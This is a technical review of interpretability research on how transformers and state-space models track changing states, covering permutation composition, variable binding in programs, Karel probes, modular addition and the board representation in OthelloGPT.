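A probe can help distinguish the sequential algorithm from the associative one. At layer 5 of a model reading 100 changes, the sequential algorithm would have computed the order only through about the fifth change. A probe for the current order should therefore be right at about 5 percent of tokens, compared with about 32 percent under the associative algorithm.

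The patching test uses two sequences, an original and an altered one, that differ only in their first change. Li and colleagues ran the model on the altered sequence but, at one layer, replaced the activations with those from the original for every token from the start up to some point. They measured how far this stretch had to extend for the model to give the original answer. This distance indicates how far information about the first change has moved along the sequence by that layer.

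| Algorithm | Probe for the current order | Stretch that must be restored |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Accuracy rises by a constant amount per layer | Grows by one token per layer |
| Parallel | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Short in early layers, then the whole sequence |
| Associative | Accuracy roughly doubles per layer | Roughly doubles per layer |
| Parity-associative | Accuracy roughly doubles per layer, but a separate probe reads odd or even perfectly from an early layer | A doubling stretch restores about half the effect, and the rest needs the whole sequence once odd or even is settled |

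### The parity shortcut

A rearrangement is *odd* if it takes an odd number of swaps and *even* otherwise. Combining two odd rearrangements or two even ones gives an even rearrangement, and combining one of each gives an odd one. To find whether the whole sequence is odd or even (its parity), a model only has to count the odd rearrangements, in any order.

Three objects start in the order ABC and go through three changes: the first two swap places, whichever object is now first moves to the end, and the last two swap places. The first and third changes are single swaps, so they are odd. The second takes two swaps, so it is even. Two odd changes make the total even, so the final order must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The model can rule out BAC, ACB and CBA without following any object. Applying the changes in order gives BAC, then ACB, then ABC.

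Parity narrows the possible orderings from six to three when there are three objects, but only from 120 to 60 when there are five. A model that uses parity in the harder task must still identify the correct ordering among the remaining 60.

### What the trained models learned

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 changes for each task and trained models on 90 percent of them. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, pretrained on ordinary text. Others used Pythia and GPT-2 models of various sizes, some pretrained and some trained from scratch.

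In both tasks, some models matched the predictions for the associative algorithm and others matched those for the parity-associative algorithm. No model showed the sequential or parallel pattern, even with three objects, where a parallel solution exists. For each model, the probe and the patching test always indicated the same algorithm. A model that uses an algorithm must match its pattern, but a match doesn't prove that the model uses that algorithm, and a trained model may combine it with other tricks.

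Further evidence comes from the attention heads. Some heads in the early layers of the parity-associative models attended mainly to odd changes, which a model would need to do to count them. In a three-object model, one such head gave odd changes significantly more attention than even ones at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative models, no head did so at more than about 3 percent of lengths with three objects or 6 percent with five. The strongest attention links in those models instead formed a tree-like pattern, with links reaching further back in later layers. The pattern contained redundant and crossing links, perhaps because the trees that produce the answers for different tokens overlap.

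Patching separated the steps in the parity-associative models by using pairs of sequences whose final orders had the same or opposite parity. When the parities matched, the stretch that had to be restored grew as in an ordinary scan. When they differed, the models determined parity at around layers 3 to 5, and restoring later activations produced answers with the wrong parity.

The form of the remaining information varied between tasks. With three objects, the activations for the six possible final orders were arranged like the corners of a triangular prism. One direction encoded parity, and the other two encoded which of three groups the order belonged to. With five objects, the activations of a Pythia-160M model clustered by object 1's final position, but the clusters for the fourth and fifth positions merged.

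#### Longer sequences

Accuracy fell steeply on sequences longer than those in training. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy dropped below 98 percent for the exact order and for its parity. In the associative models, both failed at the same length. In the parity-associative models, parity remained accurate for longer than the exact order, so the scan that supplied the rest of the information about the order evidently failed first.

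Associative models generally handled longer sequences better, but they did not learn the scan in its general form, which would work until the model ran out of layers. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and a perfect scan of 100 changes needs only seven rounds.

#### Steering the choice

During training, models that end up with the associative algorithm improve on parity and the exact order together. Models that end up with the other mechanism first learn parity for the full 100 changes and only then learn the exact order. Researchers can therefore tell early in training which mechanism a model will end up with.

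GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

Li and colleagues could also change which algorithm a model learned by adding a task before the main training. Models trained from scratch learned the parity-associative algorithm when they were first trained to predict only parity. Pretrained Pythia models otherwise tended to learn the associative algorithm, but adding the parity task consistently changed which one they learned.

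To push models toward the associative algorithm instead, the experimenters made artificial documents from the six three-object permutations, with some permutations more common under certain "topics". Models first trained from scratch to predict the next token in these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm. Training on documents of random permutations had no effect. It is not obvious why topics help, since predicting them does not require composing permutations, but the random control suggests that the documents' structure matters.

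Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them had no clear effect on which algorithm a model learned. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. All five handled sequences of 25 changes perfectly, and their accuracy differed only at 50 changes.

### Scanning compared with answering on demand

These models combine changes over successive layers. Tang and colleagues found no sign of this on box puzzles, and they suspect the reason is that the texts name the objects.

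Complexity theory gives this explanation some support. Merrill and colleagues note that Kim and Schuster's box format is not complete for $\mathsf{NC}^1$, unlike the story about trading coins. If a text says "Put the watch into Box 1" and doesn't mention the watch again, the watch is in Box 1 regardless of any earlier moves. The model therefore only has to find the latest sentence about each object and doesn't have to combine a long chain of changes in order. Order doesn't matter for the sums that Llama-3-8B can solve at the last token either, because addition gives the same total whichever number comes first.

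Li and colleagues trained their models to give the correct order after every change, which requires the current state at every token. A pretrained model reading a box puzzle has not been trained to do this. The permutation results therefore show what transformers can learn when they are trained to track the state at every step. Pretrained models might not use a scan, even on texts that require one.

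The probes could also have missed a scan in the box experiments. Tang and colleagues looked for a box's older contents in earlier layers, but in a scan the last token does not pass through the older states. After layer 3, that token holds the combined effect of the latest eight changes, which is a rule for turning one state into another. So the result is good evidence against the sequential algorithm but weaker evidence against a scan. Probes for the combined effect of neighbouring operations would be a better test for a scan.

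Oh and Demberg's experiments on Gemma-2-9B are closer to the permutation task, since their swap sentences name boxes and not objects. But they use only one swap, so the model has no sequence of changes to combine. A text with many swaps among the same five boxes would be the permutation task in plain English. Testing a pretrained model on such a text, without further training, would show whether it switches to a scan when looking up the latest mention is no longer enough. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the two mechanisms they describe for situations described in natural language.

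### Recurrent and state-space models

A recurrent neural network (RNN) avoids the transformer's limit by carrying a memory vector through the text and updating it at each token. One layer is enough to track a sequence of permutations of any length. But an RNN is slower to train, because it has to process the tokens in order, while a transformer can process a whole training text at once.

*State-space models* simplify the RNN to make it easier to run in parallel. A typical layer updates its memory $h$ as follows:

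$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the input at token $i$, and the *transition matrix* $A_i$ determines what happens to the old memory. Merrill and colleagues proved that two influential early designs, S4 and Mamba, have the same kind of limit on state tracking as transformers, even though they carry a memory forward.

The proof writes out the memory in full. By token $i$, the contribution of an earlier input $x_j$ has become

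$$A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j x_j$$

so the question is how hard it is to compute the product of the transition matrices. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, and the product is just a power of that matrix. Mamba lets the matrix vary with the input but keeps it *diagonal*, which means that it multiplies each memory entry by its own number. The matrix product then reduces to separate products of ordinary numbers. A $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit can compute both kinds of product, again assuming precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. If the conjecture holds, neither design can compose five-object permutations at every length.

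#### Richer transition matrices

To lift the limit, Merrill and colleagues let the input determine the whole matrix, including the entries off the diagonal. Such a matrix can perform a swap directly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} b \\ a \end{pmatrix}$$

With five positions, a 5-by-5 matrix can represent any permutation, and multiplying the matrices in order composes the changes. One layer can therefore track a sequence of permutations of any length. Much of the computation can still run in parallel, because matrix multiplication is associative and a scan can combine the matrices in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the length of the sequence. Adding a nonlinear step to every memory update also lets the layer track sequences of any length, but it turns the layer into an RNN, which is much harder to run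 in parallel.

The swap matrix has a property that Mamba's matrices lack. An *eigenvalue* of a matrix is the factor by which it stretches a vector whose line it leaves unchanged. Suppose a layer stores two arrangements as the vectors $u$ and $v$, and a swap must turn each into the other. If $b$ is whatever the input adds to the memory, then

$$Au + b = v, \qquad Av + b = u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A(u-v) = -(u-v)$$

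A matrix that exchanges two states must have $-1$ as an eigenvalue. In a Mamba layer with real-valued parameters, the diagonal entries are exponentials, which are always positive, so the layer can't even exchange the two positions of a light switch. If negative values are allowed, the layer can track the switch with a single number. It multiplies the number by $-1$ at every flip and by $1$ otherwise, which gives the parity of the flips for a sequence of any length.

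Negative eigenvalues alone do not make five-object tracking possible, because the proof by Merrill and colleagues covers every diagonal matrix, including those with negative entries. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, while the result of a series of swaps depends on the order. The layer also needs matrices that mix the memory entries. One compact choice is a *reflection*:

$$A = I - 2vv^\top$$

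where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing and $v$ has length 1. This reverses the direction $v$, with eigenvalue $-1$, and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. With $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, it is exactly the swap matrix above. Some permutations of five objects take four swaps, so a layer that receives a whole permutation as one token may have to apply four reflections at that token.

#### Tests with small models

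Merrill and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three sets of 60 changes: the even permutations of five objects, a solvable set in which order also matters, and addition modulo 60. They measured how many layers each architecture needed to exceed 90 percent accuracy on whole sequences. An RNN and a state-space model with full input-dependent matrices needed one layer on all three sets, whatever the sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer on the first two sets.

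The result for the solvable set is surprising because $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers. These architectures may be able to express only part of $\mathsf{TC}^0$, or training may fail to find a fixed-depth solution that exists. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports a conjecture that transformers cannot express everything in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which would fit the first explanation, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. On both sets, transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 or Mamba, and often more, so state-space models can have a practical advantage on sequences of moderate length despite sharing the theoretical limit.

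It is less clear how well the richer matrices work in a large language model. Merrill and colleagues warn that multiplying many of them could make the training signal vanish or explode, though multiplying many ordinary numbers, as Mamba does, carries a similar risk.

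## How a model follows variables through a program

In a program, the value of a variable can depend on a chain of earlier lines. If z is set to q, q is set to b, and b is set to 8, then z is 8, even though no line assigns 8 to z directly. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a model can follow such a chain without writing out any intermediate steps.

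The model was a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters, trained from scratch only on short programs. Each program has 16 assignments that set a variable to either a digit or the value of an earlier variable. A 17th line names one variable, and the model has to output its value. Finding that value takes one to four steps back through the assignments. The other lines are distractors, and some branch off the chain that leads to the answer. After training, the model was right on over 99.9 percent of new programs.

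### One chain, layer by layer

Suppose a program contains these lines, with distractors before and between them, and ends by asking for z:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
```

Wu and colleagues patched in activations from a copy of the program with another digit in place of the 8, and noted where this made the model output the new digit. The results give roughly this route, where "6.5" means head 5 in layer 6:

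| Where the value is | Approximate layer | Heads that bring it there |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 in "b = 8" | up to 6 | none |
| The b in "q = b" | 7–8 | 6.5 and, less so, 7.7 |
| The q in "z = q" | 8–9 | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| The z in the question | 10 | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| The colon after it, where the model answers | last layers | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

The value moves along the right-hand sides because the model processes the b in "b = 8" before it reads the 8. Head 8.3 helps with both the second and third steps, so the model seems to reuse some components across steps.

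To resolve the b in "q = b" to 8, the model needs information at the 8 that links it to b. In the residual stream entering layer 6, at the right-hand token of a line, Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that encode a digit and 26 that encode the name on the left. Patching only the digit directions changed the output as predicted in 92 percent of cases, and patching only the name directions did so in 87 percent. The activations at the 8 therefore encode both "8" and "b", so the model can retrieve the value at a later b by matching the name. This is a lookback with the variable's name as the address and its value as the payload.

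*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found a similar solution in a different kind of network, trained with few nonzero weights. In the task, a Python variable called "current" starts as either a set or a string. One head copies the name "current" onto the token for the set or string. Two layers later, another head uses the name to find that token and copies its contents to the end of the sequence. The method suits code because in an assignment the name comes before the value, unlike in "the apple is in Box F".

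### Longer chains

The route is less clear for longer chains. In four-step programs, patching one token at a time could trace the value only as far as the second link, though the model still answered correctly. Wu and colleagues also tested chains of up to 13 steps and found that accuracy stayed high as long as the answer was not on one of the first lines. They take this as a sign that the model uses a systematic method.

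If the value moved only one link per layer between layers 6 and 10, the model could not follow a chain of 13 links. It might combine links first, turning "z = q" and "q = b" into "z = b", as an associative scan would. That could also explain why single-token patches lose the value in four-step programs, but the experiments do not test it. The model might also be guessing from a small set of digits. A 13-step chain takes 13 assignments, so if the test programs had the usual 16, they contained at most four digits to choose from.

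The model doesn't appear to keep a table of every variable. Linear probes at the end of each line, trained to read the current values of all 26 possible variables, recovered at best 31 percent of the assigned values and 9 percent of complete states. The patching results suggest that the model leaves values at the tokens where they were assigned and retrieves the ones needed to answer the question. As with the box puzzles, a probe on a single vector would miss values stored this way.

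### A shortcut that training keeps

The model did not learn this method gradually. Its accuracy rose in jumps:

1. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 percent of the time.
2. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent and stayed there until about step 14,000. The model was mostly giving the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second.
3. Accuracy rose again, to over 99 percent, as the model learned to follow chains.

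Answering with the first line's digit works so often because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. The first line always assigns a digit, since no variable exists before it, and their sampling favoured long chains, which tend to start early. Training runs from six random starting points all went through the same phases.

The finished model still uses the first-line shortcut, but the second-line shortcut faded during training. When the answer is on the first line, its digit usually reaches the final colon by layer 2, without passing through the chain. Patching that position changed the answer in over 80 percent of such programs throughout training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's general method developed on top of the first-line shortcut, and that the model overrides the shortcut when it would give the wrong answer. They do not explain how the model detects those cases.

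The shortcut also makes the model sensitive to program length. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the second line or later, but when it was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. Testing only on standard-length programs would not have revealed this.

### What a chain of single assignments leaves out

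In the examples Wu and colleagues give, each variable is assigned only once, so the model can follow a chain by repeated retrieval without updating anything. Overwriting makes the problem harder. The program "x = 3, y = x + 2, x = 7" assigns x twice, so a search by name finds two values, and the right one depends on where the search starts. Computing y requires 3, while answering a question about x at the end requires 7. Preferring the latest match might be enough, but these experiments do not show whether the model learns to do that.

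Loops and branches are also missing. A loop requires the model to apply the same line repeatedly, to different values each time. In a branch, only some assignments take effect, so the model has to evaluate a condition to determine which line to read.

### Probing the state of a program as the model writes it

Earlier work had looked at a state that does change from line to line. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version has no loops or branches and only five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

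Researchers trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 500,000 examples. Each example shows five pairs of grids, before and after a program runs, followed by the program. The training text never shows the grids in between. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4 percent of the time.

As the model wrote programs, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it was facing an obstacle. Across the three, a linear probe averaged 63.2 percent accuracy, a one-layer neural network 79.1 percent and a two-layer network 82.3 percent. During the second half of training, probe accuracy rose in close correlation with the model's ability to write correct programs.

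These more powerful probes might learn to run the program themselves, using activations that hold only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations and the programs but changed what the instructions mean. They computed where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict that from the same activations. If the activations held only the starting grids and the list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

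They used two sets of new meanings. "Flip" swaps left and right turns, and "adversarial" reassigns all five instructions, so that "turn right", for example, moves the robot forward.

| Probe | Real meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings, which is evidence that the model represents something about the robot's real state. The large drops under the adversarial meanings are partly misleading, though, because those meanings leave more to keep track of. Every instruction can affect the robot's position or direction, including the two marker instructions, which affect neither under the real meanings.

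The flip is a fairer comparison because it leaves the difficulty about the same. The two-layer probe lost only 1.7 points on it, so much of that probe's 82.3 percent could come from its own computation. But the flip is also a lenient test, because when no obstacles are in the way, the flipped path is a mirror image of the real one, and a probe could predict it by reflecting a state that the model does represent. The linear probe's loss of 5.9 points is more convincing, since that probe can do the least interpreting of its own.

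Jin and Rinard did not test whether changing the represented state would make the model write a different program, so it remains open whether the model uses that state.

### Joining lookup to arithmetic

Programs also calculate with the values they look up. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?". The addition is modulo 59, so totals wrap round like hours on a clock. Here the answer is 36, while a + 19 would give 61 − 59 = 2. Either number in the sum, or both, can be a variable.

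The network is small enough to trace in full:

1. In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it and stores its name. The 17 now carries "b".
2. Also in layer 1, the final "=" attends to the two terms of the sum, b and 19.
3. In layer 2, the "=" attends to the 17, because the name stored there matches, and to the 19 directly.
4. The layer-2 MLP receives the sum of the vectors for 17 and 19 and computes 36.

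The first three steps use the same trick as the larger model of Wu and colleagues, with the variable's name stored at its value. The fourth uses waves. For numbers $n$ and $m$, the input to a neuron in the MLP has the form

$$h_k(n,m) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{59} + \alpha_k\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{59} + \beta_k\right)$$

where $k$ sets the frequency of the wave, and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ shift it. Each wave repeats every 59 numbers, which takes care of the wrapping. When the network adds up many neurons, the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

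Exoo and colleagues then asked whether the network has one adder for both numbers and variables or a separate one for each. The vector entering the MLP was almost the same for "3 + 4" as for a sum in which a variable stood for the 3. When they ran only the final part of the network on pairs of numbers, it gave the right total for 99.94 percent of the pairs.

A shared adder lets the network handle combinations it has never seen. The experimenters removed about 30 percent of number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. The network still solved 99.4 percent of the sums that used these missing pairs. It also solved 99.6 percent of sums in which a variable appeared on a side where it had never appeared in training.

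However, the network never has to store a result. A line like "d = b + 19" followed by a question about d + 4 would require it to compute a value, attach that value to a name and find it again. It could not do that because its only MLP comes after the last attention layer, so by the time the network has the total, no attention layer remains to move it to another token.

### Why variable lookup comes late in training

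Exoo and colleagues' network learned addition first, in about 5,000 steps. It then learned to look up variables abruptly, between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Its last improvement came around step 15,000, when it corrected its handling of one variable in a position held out of training. Exoo and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network that can already add, that the first training step on sums with one variable mainly strengthens the match between the variable in the sum and the same name stored at its number. Learning addition first makes lookup easier to learn, because fetching the right number is immediately useful once the network can add.

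Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer a broader explanation for why such links take so long to appear. Early in training, they argue, attention heads attend to common tokens such as "=" and ";", which help with easy predictions. If one of these matches a head's query with score $s_{\text{syn}}$ and the token that matters has the lower score $s_{\text{sem}}$, the attention weight on the latter is about

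$$A_{\text{sem}} \approx e^{-(s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{sem}})}$$

The training signal that would raise $s_{\text{sem}}$ is proportional to this weight. With a gap of 5, the weight is about 0.007, so training barely raises $s_{\text{sem}}$. Zhao and Du call this *gradient starvation*. Learning speeds up only when the head's bias toward punctuation weakens.

They tested the idea on a small transformer trained on synthetic code. The model learned variable links sooner when they blocked the training signal from punctuation or removed most of the punctuation from the data. It learned them later when they added noise to the signal from variable names. These results support the idea that the two signals compete, at least in small models. In Wu and colleagues' model, the competition came from a first-line shortcut, and it is an open question whether the same mechanism explains that model's long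 plateau.

In larger models, Zhao and Du looked for heads that attend from a use of a variable to its definition in real Python and JavaScript code. They hid one use of a variable and had the model fill in the name. Switching off the eight strongest such heads reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Python from 33.5 to 26.5 percent, while switching off eight random heads reduced it to 29.5 percent. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy fell from 89.0 to 85.3 percent without the strongest heads and to 88.2 percent without random ones. The heads therefore contribute, but both models keep most of their accuracy without them. Fine-tuning the same heads to attend more to definitions raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points across both models and languages, at least twice the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. These figures measure whether the model picks the right name, not whether it tracks the variable's value.

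### Overwritten variables in pretrained code models

Few experiments follow a variable's value inside a pretrained model after the program has overwritten it. The closest is by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, who tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on short Python programs with one-digit answers. In one program, a starts at 3 and b at 4, and this line runs four times:

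```
a, b = b, a + 1
```

The pair goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so a ends as 5. Some programs use a loop for this, and matched programs repeat the line four times instead.

Chen and colleagues examined the activations at the last token before the answer in two ways. They used a linear probe to test whether the answer was readable from the activations. They also patched the activations into a prompt that contained the question but no code, then ran the model's remaining layers. If the model produced the right digit, the answer was already in a form those layers could use.

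The answer usually became readable well before it became usable. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap averaged 10.7 layers, about 38 percent of the model's depth. A probe choosing among ten digits can be right by luck at an early layer, which would exaggerate the gap, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required the probe to be right at two or three layers in a row.

The answers to loops and repeated lines became readable at about the same depth, but the answer to a loop more often became usable. For programs that update two variables, the experimenters traced this advantage to MLPs near the end of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Copying the output of two of these MLPs from the loop run into the matching repeated-line run closed 83 percent of the gap in the score for the right answer, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong outputs, so these two MLPs don't fully explain the advantage.

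Function calls were harder. The model reached a usable answer and kept it to the end in 61.1 percent of programs with one call, but in only 2.5 percent of those with three nested calls. On longer arithmetic, the model failed in a different way. The right answer often became usable in some layer, but later layers replaced it with a wrong one.

These results concern the final answer at the final token. They don't show whether the model represents (4, 4) and (4, 5) along the way, or what happens to the old value of a. *CodeRL+* (2025), which probed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for variables' values when a function finishes, doesn't show this either.

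In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed four code models on real Python functions, looking for a variable's final value in cases where the model's own answer was wrong. The probes did about as well as picking at random from the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31 percent of the time. On synthetic programs where the value did not appear in the text, probes on six models beat the corresponding baseline by a factor of 5.8 to 9.3. But the probes never did better than the model's own scores for the possible answers, so there was no sign of a correct value inside the model that was not reflected in its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha have not released all the code and data behind these results.

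*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), an earlier study of simple pairings, found that probes could often recover the right item when a model named the wrong one. The paper lists pairings overwritten by a later instruction as a limitation of this finding.

A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the code it is applied. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) probed five models for the role a variable plays, such as holding the most recent item. Probes for changes in role were 50 to 59 percent accurate at the variable's name in an assignment, which is close to chance, but 79 to 92 percent accurate at the end of the statement. The name comes before the expression that determines the role, just as it comes before the value. A search for overwritten values would therefore have to probe for both the old and new values after each assignment, then patch each one to see which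 the model uses.

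## Board states in models trained on Othello

Moves in a board game keep overwriting the state of the board. The rules determine what is on every square after each move, so an experimenter can check a model's activations against the full state. Othello is the game researchers have studied most closely in this way.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4, and the game opens E3, F3, F4. Black's disc on E3 turns E4 black, White's on F3 turns it white again, and Black's on F4 turns it black again. E4 has changed colour three times without appearing in the list of moves, so a model can't find its colour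 by looking up the last move on that square.

### A model that sees only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters from scratch on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game is a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each square where a player put a disc. The data contain no boards, colours or rules. The square names are arbitrary symbols to the model, so they don't indicate that C4 is next to B4.

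The trained model, usually called OthelloGPT, made an illegal top prediction 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, the experimenters trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 percent. A third version, trained on only about 140,000 games from human championships, had an error rate of 5.17 percent.

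Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with one hidden layer did well. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained row matters because a nonlinear probe might be able to compute the board itself from a record of the moves. On the untrained model, the nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one, so the trained model must do most of the computation behind the 1.7 percent figure.

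To test whether the model uses this information, the experimenters picked a square and adjusted the activations at the last token until the probe reported a different colour there. Each adjustment has the form

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Later layers can partly restore the original colour from information that the edit did not touch, so the experimenters repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the eighth.

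Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the altered board allows five moves, the model's top five predictions should be those five. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the altered boards, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones. After the edit, the average was 0.12. On another 1,000 boards, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No legal game can reach these boards, so memorised move sequences can't easily explain the improvement.

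### Mine and yours

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a different set of labels makes the board linearly readable. The model codes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In the opening above, the two codes come apart like this:

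| Moves so far | Player to move | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black | white, yours | black, mine |
| E3 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| E3, F3 | Black | white, yours | black, mine |
| E3, F3, F4 | White | black, yours | black, yours |

The disc on E4 changes colour with every move, so its label is always "yours", meaning it belongs to the opponent of the player to move. The disc on E5 keeps its colour, so its label alternates between "mine" and "yours". These labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. Whichever colour is moving, a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the player's own.

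A fixed black/white code hides the pattern from a linear probe for a simple reason. Let $r$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $p$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour is then the product $rp$, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe that reads $r$ and $p$ would need weights such that

$$ar + bp + d > 0 \text{ for black}, \qquad ar + bp + d < 0 \text{ for white}$$

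A disc is black when $r$ and $p$ are both 1 or both −1, and adding the linear probe's inequalities for those two cases gives $2d > 0$. It is white when $r$ and $p$ differ, and adding the inequalities for those two cases gives $2d < 0$. No weights can satisfy both results. A hidden layer can compute the product $rp$, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

With the new labels, linear probes classified 90.9 percent of squares correctly after the first layer and 99.6 percent after the seventh. With black and white labels, their accuracy never exceeded 75 percent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extended the experiment to seven kinds of language model, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

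#### Editing the board by addition

A linear code also makes the board easier to edit. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}}$$

They also tried erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction. The method requires adding the direction at several layers, but it doesn't require repeated gradient steps. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves.

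| Edit | No change to activations | Gradient method | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The model could still hold a second copy of the board elsewhere in its activations. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked for one by deleting a square's probe directions at the end of layer 5 and training a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, which is chance for three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, though a nonlinear one could survive the deletion.

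In OthelloGPT, a single vector holds the owner of every disc, whereas linear probes on a single vector failed to recover the contents of all the boxes in box puzzles. Training probably explains much of the difference. Any part of the board can affect which moves are legal, so OthelloGPT needs the current state at every token, as do the models trained on permutations.

### From a list of moves to a board

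Whether a square is empty is easy to track, because a square stays empty until someone plays there and is occupied from then on. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy earlier moves to the current token, in directions nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" directions. A probe that only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones was 76.8 percent accurate before this step and 98.9 percent after it.

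Who placed each disc is a useful starting point for working out who owns it. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, sorted the heads of a similar eight-layer model by what they attend to. Nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers fell into one of these two groups, compared with only about a quarter in the last layer.

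The model then has to account for flips, which is much harder. A person would do this by updating a board after each move. Nanda and colleagues found a possible sign that the model also updates a board, since linear probes could also read which discs the latest move had flipped. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false reports, was 97 out of 100. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, the model's predictions moved towards those for a board where that disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

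Even so, the model can't build the board by applying one move after another. Each move's flips depend on the colours left by earlier flips, so a 60-move game would need about 60 layers at one layer per move, and the model has only eight. Nanda and colleagues describe the flip signal as unexpected and do not explain its role in computing the board.

An associative scan would also be awkward here. Unlike a swap of positions, the effect of an Othello move depends on the colours already on the board, so a combined pair of moves would have to specify different results for many boards.

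Instead, the model seems to compute a rough board at each token and correct it over several layers, using the moves and any partial results from earlier tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives indirect evidence that those partial results matter. It compares an ordinary six-layer Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training at each token ignores any benefit to later predictions. The myopic model trained less stably, performed worse and represented much less of the board. However, the unstable training could have caused both the worse performance and the weaker board representation.

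#### Where the model uses the board

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although probes were close to their most accurate there. By then the model has apparently already used the board state to choose its predictions and no longer uses it.

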